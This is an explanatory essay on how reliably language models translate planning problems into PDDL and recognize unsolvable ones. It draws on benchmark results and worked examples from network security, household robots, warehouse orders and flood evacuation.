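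Translation errors of both sorts occur in practice. *Planetarium* (2024), a benchmark for translating descriptions into PDDL, distinguishes invalid PDDL, valid PDDL with no plan, and PDDL that has a plan but describes a different problem. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that more than 96% of translations on this benchmark were valid PDDL, but only 25% to 34% had the right meaning. Newer models may do better, since the benchmark dates from 2024. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) similarly found that GPT models made few syntax errors but often got the meaning wrong. Mistakes across all the models included missing facts and incorrect action effects, like those in the Blocksworld examples. A planner rejects a file with a syntax error but can't detect a missing effect.

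Asking a language model to check the translation may not help much. In a preliminary experiment in *Text2World* (2025), a language model judged whether PDDL domain files contained errors of meaning. It was right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing.

An automatic repair step could hide the fact that a request is impossible. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) has a model compare the PDDL with the original description. If the text is ambiguous and only one reading leaves the problem executable, the prompt tells the model to prefer that reading unless the text clearly rules it out. This is sensible when most requests are possible. But suppose a user asks for block a on b, b on c, and a on c, and means that a should sit directly on c. If the model reads the last "on" as "above", the request becomes solvable, and the user may never learn that what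 they wanted was impossible.

Some goals can't be expressed in PDDL. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) tests models on 45 such goals and 45 that PDDL can express. People with no PDDL experience wrote more than half of them. If a model forces an inexpressible goal into PDDL, the planner works on a different problem, and neither a plan nor a proof of unsolvability applies to the original goal.

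Translation is safer when the model has less to translate. *ONTOPLAN* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot system whose actions and vocabulary people defined in advance. The initial state comes from a database of the building, GPT-4o writes only the goals and constraints, and Fast Downward finds the plan. On 150 tasks, the system returned 149 plans, all of which could be carried out from start to finish, but only about 133 did what the user had asked. Most of the failures came from choosing the wrong object or place, which a validator can't detect because the plan still achieves the stated goal.

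Nam and colleagues also gave the system ten impossible tasks, such as fetching a skateboard from a house that has none. It asked for clarification on nine and made a plan for the wrong goal on the tenth. This is encouraging, but ten tasks is a small sample, and a database search is enough to show that the skateboard is missing. The results also don't show how often the system asks unnecessary questions. In the main test, an automatic reply told it to stop asking and make reasonable assumptions.

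### When "no attack exists" is the answer people want

Valmeekam and colleagues mention network security as a practical reason for recognizing unsolvable problems, since the analyst hopes that no plan of attack exists. If the network is safe but the model returns an attack plan anyway, VAL rejects the plan and the analyst has only lost some time. If the network is open to attack but the model's answer is that no plan exists, there is nothing for VAL to check, and the analyst may leave the network as it is. The false impossibility rate is therefore more important. At the rates o1-preview had on obfuscated Blocksworld, if half the networks were safe, 42% of those it classified as safe would be open to attack.

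Repeated queries increase the risk of wrongly concluding that a network is safe. Suppose an analyst asks for an attack plan, fixes the weakness the plan exploits, and repeats this until the model answers that no plan exists. If the network has five weaknesses to fix one after another, the model has five chances to give that answer wrongly before the network is safe. With a false impossibility rate of 11.5%, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.885⁵, or about 46%, assuming that the errors are independent. Even at a rate of 0.5%, the chance is about 2.5%.

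Language models can still help find attacks here, since VAL can check every attack they suggest. To show that no attack exists, the analyst needs a complete planner and preferably a certificate. Even then, the proof covers only the actions in the domain file. It doesn't rule out an attack that uses an undiscovered software flaw, or one that tricks an employee into revealing a password over the phone if the analyst hasn't included that action.

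Mistakes in the files are also harder to notice when the planner finds no attack. If the files contain a connection that doesn't exist, the planner may use it in a plan, where the analyst can see the mistake. But when a real connection is missing, the planner reports that there is no attack, which leaves no plan to inspect. As a precaution, the analyst can add a known weakness to the files. If the planner still finds no attack, something else is probably missing. If it does find the attack, that shows only that this route is modelled correctly.

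### Naming the goals that conflict

A bare statement that no plan exists gives the user little to check. A planner can do better by identifying which goals can't be achieved together. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, use two kinds of goal set for this:

- A minimal unsolvable subset is a set of goals that can't all be achieved, although every smaller selection from it can.
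- A minimal correction set is a set of goals whose removal makes the problem solvable, where removing only some of them would not be enough.

In their example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Dinner and the match are both in the evening, so those two goals form the only minimal unsolvable subset. There are two minimal correction sets, one with only dinner and the other with only the match. Shopping is in neither, so giving it up would not help.

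The explanation gives the parent a specific claim to check. If the match is actually in the morning, the parent can see at once that the problem was described wrongly. Comparing the whole PDDL file with the family's plans would take much longer.

A machine can also easily verify part of the explanation. If a minimal unsolvable subset has four goals, four plans, each leaving out a different goal, can show that every smaller selection is achievable, and VAL can check all four plans. The claim that the four goals can't be achieved together still needs a proof, but that proof can ignore the user's other goals.

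Naming goals helps less when the obstacle is something other than the goals. If no truck is available in the destination city, the minimal unsolvable subset may contain just one goal, that the parcel be delivered. The user learns which goal to give up but not that another truck would solve the problem. *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* describes a 2024 system that can suggest changes other than dropping a goal. It translates travel requests into logical and arithmetic conditions, and a program called an SMT solver decides whether they can all hold together. If they can't, a language model suggests changes such as a higher budget, until the user accepts one that works or time runs out.

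Large problems can have too many conflicts to list. Fouilhé and colleagues asked 131 people to plan an afternoon with 19 goals, which had 224 minimal unsolvable subsets and 313 minimal correction sets. About half the participants chose from fixed questions and received template answers. The others asked questions in their own words, and a language model translated the questions and summarized the planner's explanations. Participants who used the language model rated the explanations as more helpful, but their plans scored only slightly higher, averaging 20.8 out of 27 compared with 20.5.

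The language model could also introduce errors. It correctly identified the type and subject of 91 out of 100 sampled questions. Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure whether its summaries were accurate. They also did not test whether people would notice a false claim that goals conflict, because every explanation came from a planner working with a correct model of the problem.

### When weak detection costs only time

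Failing to recognize unsolvable problems arguably often matters little. In the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than the best classical planner when the validator VAL discarded the invalid plans. A user with a correct formal model and a validator will never act on an invalid plan, however rarely the language model recognizes unsolvable problems. If nearly all the user's problems are solvable, the few unsolvable ones add some computing time.

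Suppose a warehouse system handles 1,000 orders a day, ten of which can't be fulfilled, and a validator checks every plan. If the model solves each possible order on the first attempt, and the system passes each impossible one to a person after ten failures, 100 of the 1,090 attempts are wasted. Perfect detection would save less than a tenth of the computing time.

Rejecting orders that could be fulfilled could do more harm in this warehouse than failing to recognize impossible ones. At Gemini 3 Pro's rates on hard mazes, the model would correctly call about nine orders a day impossible, but it might also reject up to 40 that could be fulfilled. When the model claims that no plan exists, the system should therefore try again or run a classical planner. The planners in the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues typically took seconds on one processor core. They did better than Gemini in some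 domains and worse in others, so running both should solve more problems than running either alone.

This argument fails without a formal model, because nothing reliably rejects the invalid plans. A person who asks a chatbot to schedule a house move around two jobs and a school run probably has no PDDL file for it. If the schedule is impossible, the chatbot will probably produce a convincing plan that goes wrong on the day. Checking individual conditions, such as opening hours and driving times, will catch some mistakes but miss those that involve conditions nobody thought to check.

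It also fails if the first check happens while the plan is being carried out and the actions can't be undone. If a van uses most of its fuel on the first delivery and the second proves impossible, the user may have lost the chance to make the more important delivery. Valmeekam and colleagues warn that models that confidently produce incorrect plans should not be used in safety-critical settings or where mistakes are irreversible. Validating the whole plan before the first action avoids this problem if the formal model is accurate.

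Suppose an emergency planner needs to evacuate a valley by road before a flood arrives, but the roads can't carry that many cars in time. If a system spends an hour proposing routes and a validator rejects each one, no bad plan gets through, but the planner has lost an hour in which helicopters could have been on their way. Under that pressure, someone may also decide to follow the route that came closest to passing. A time limit agreed in advance would help. Once it expired, the planner would treat the problem as unresolved and turn to helicopters without waiting for proof that the roads are insufficient.
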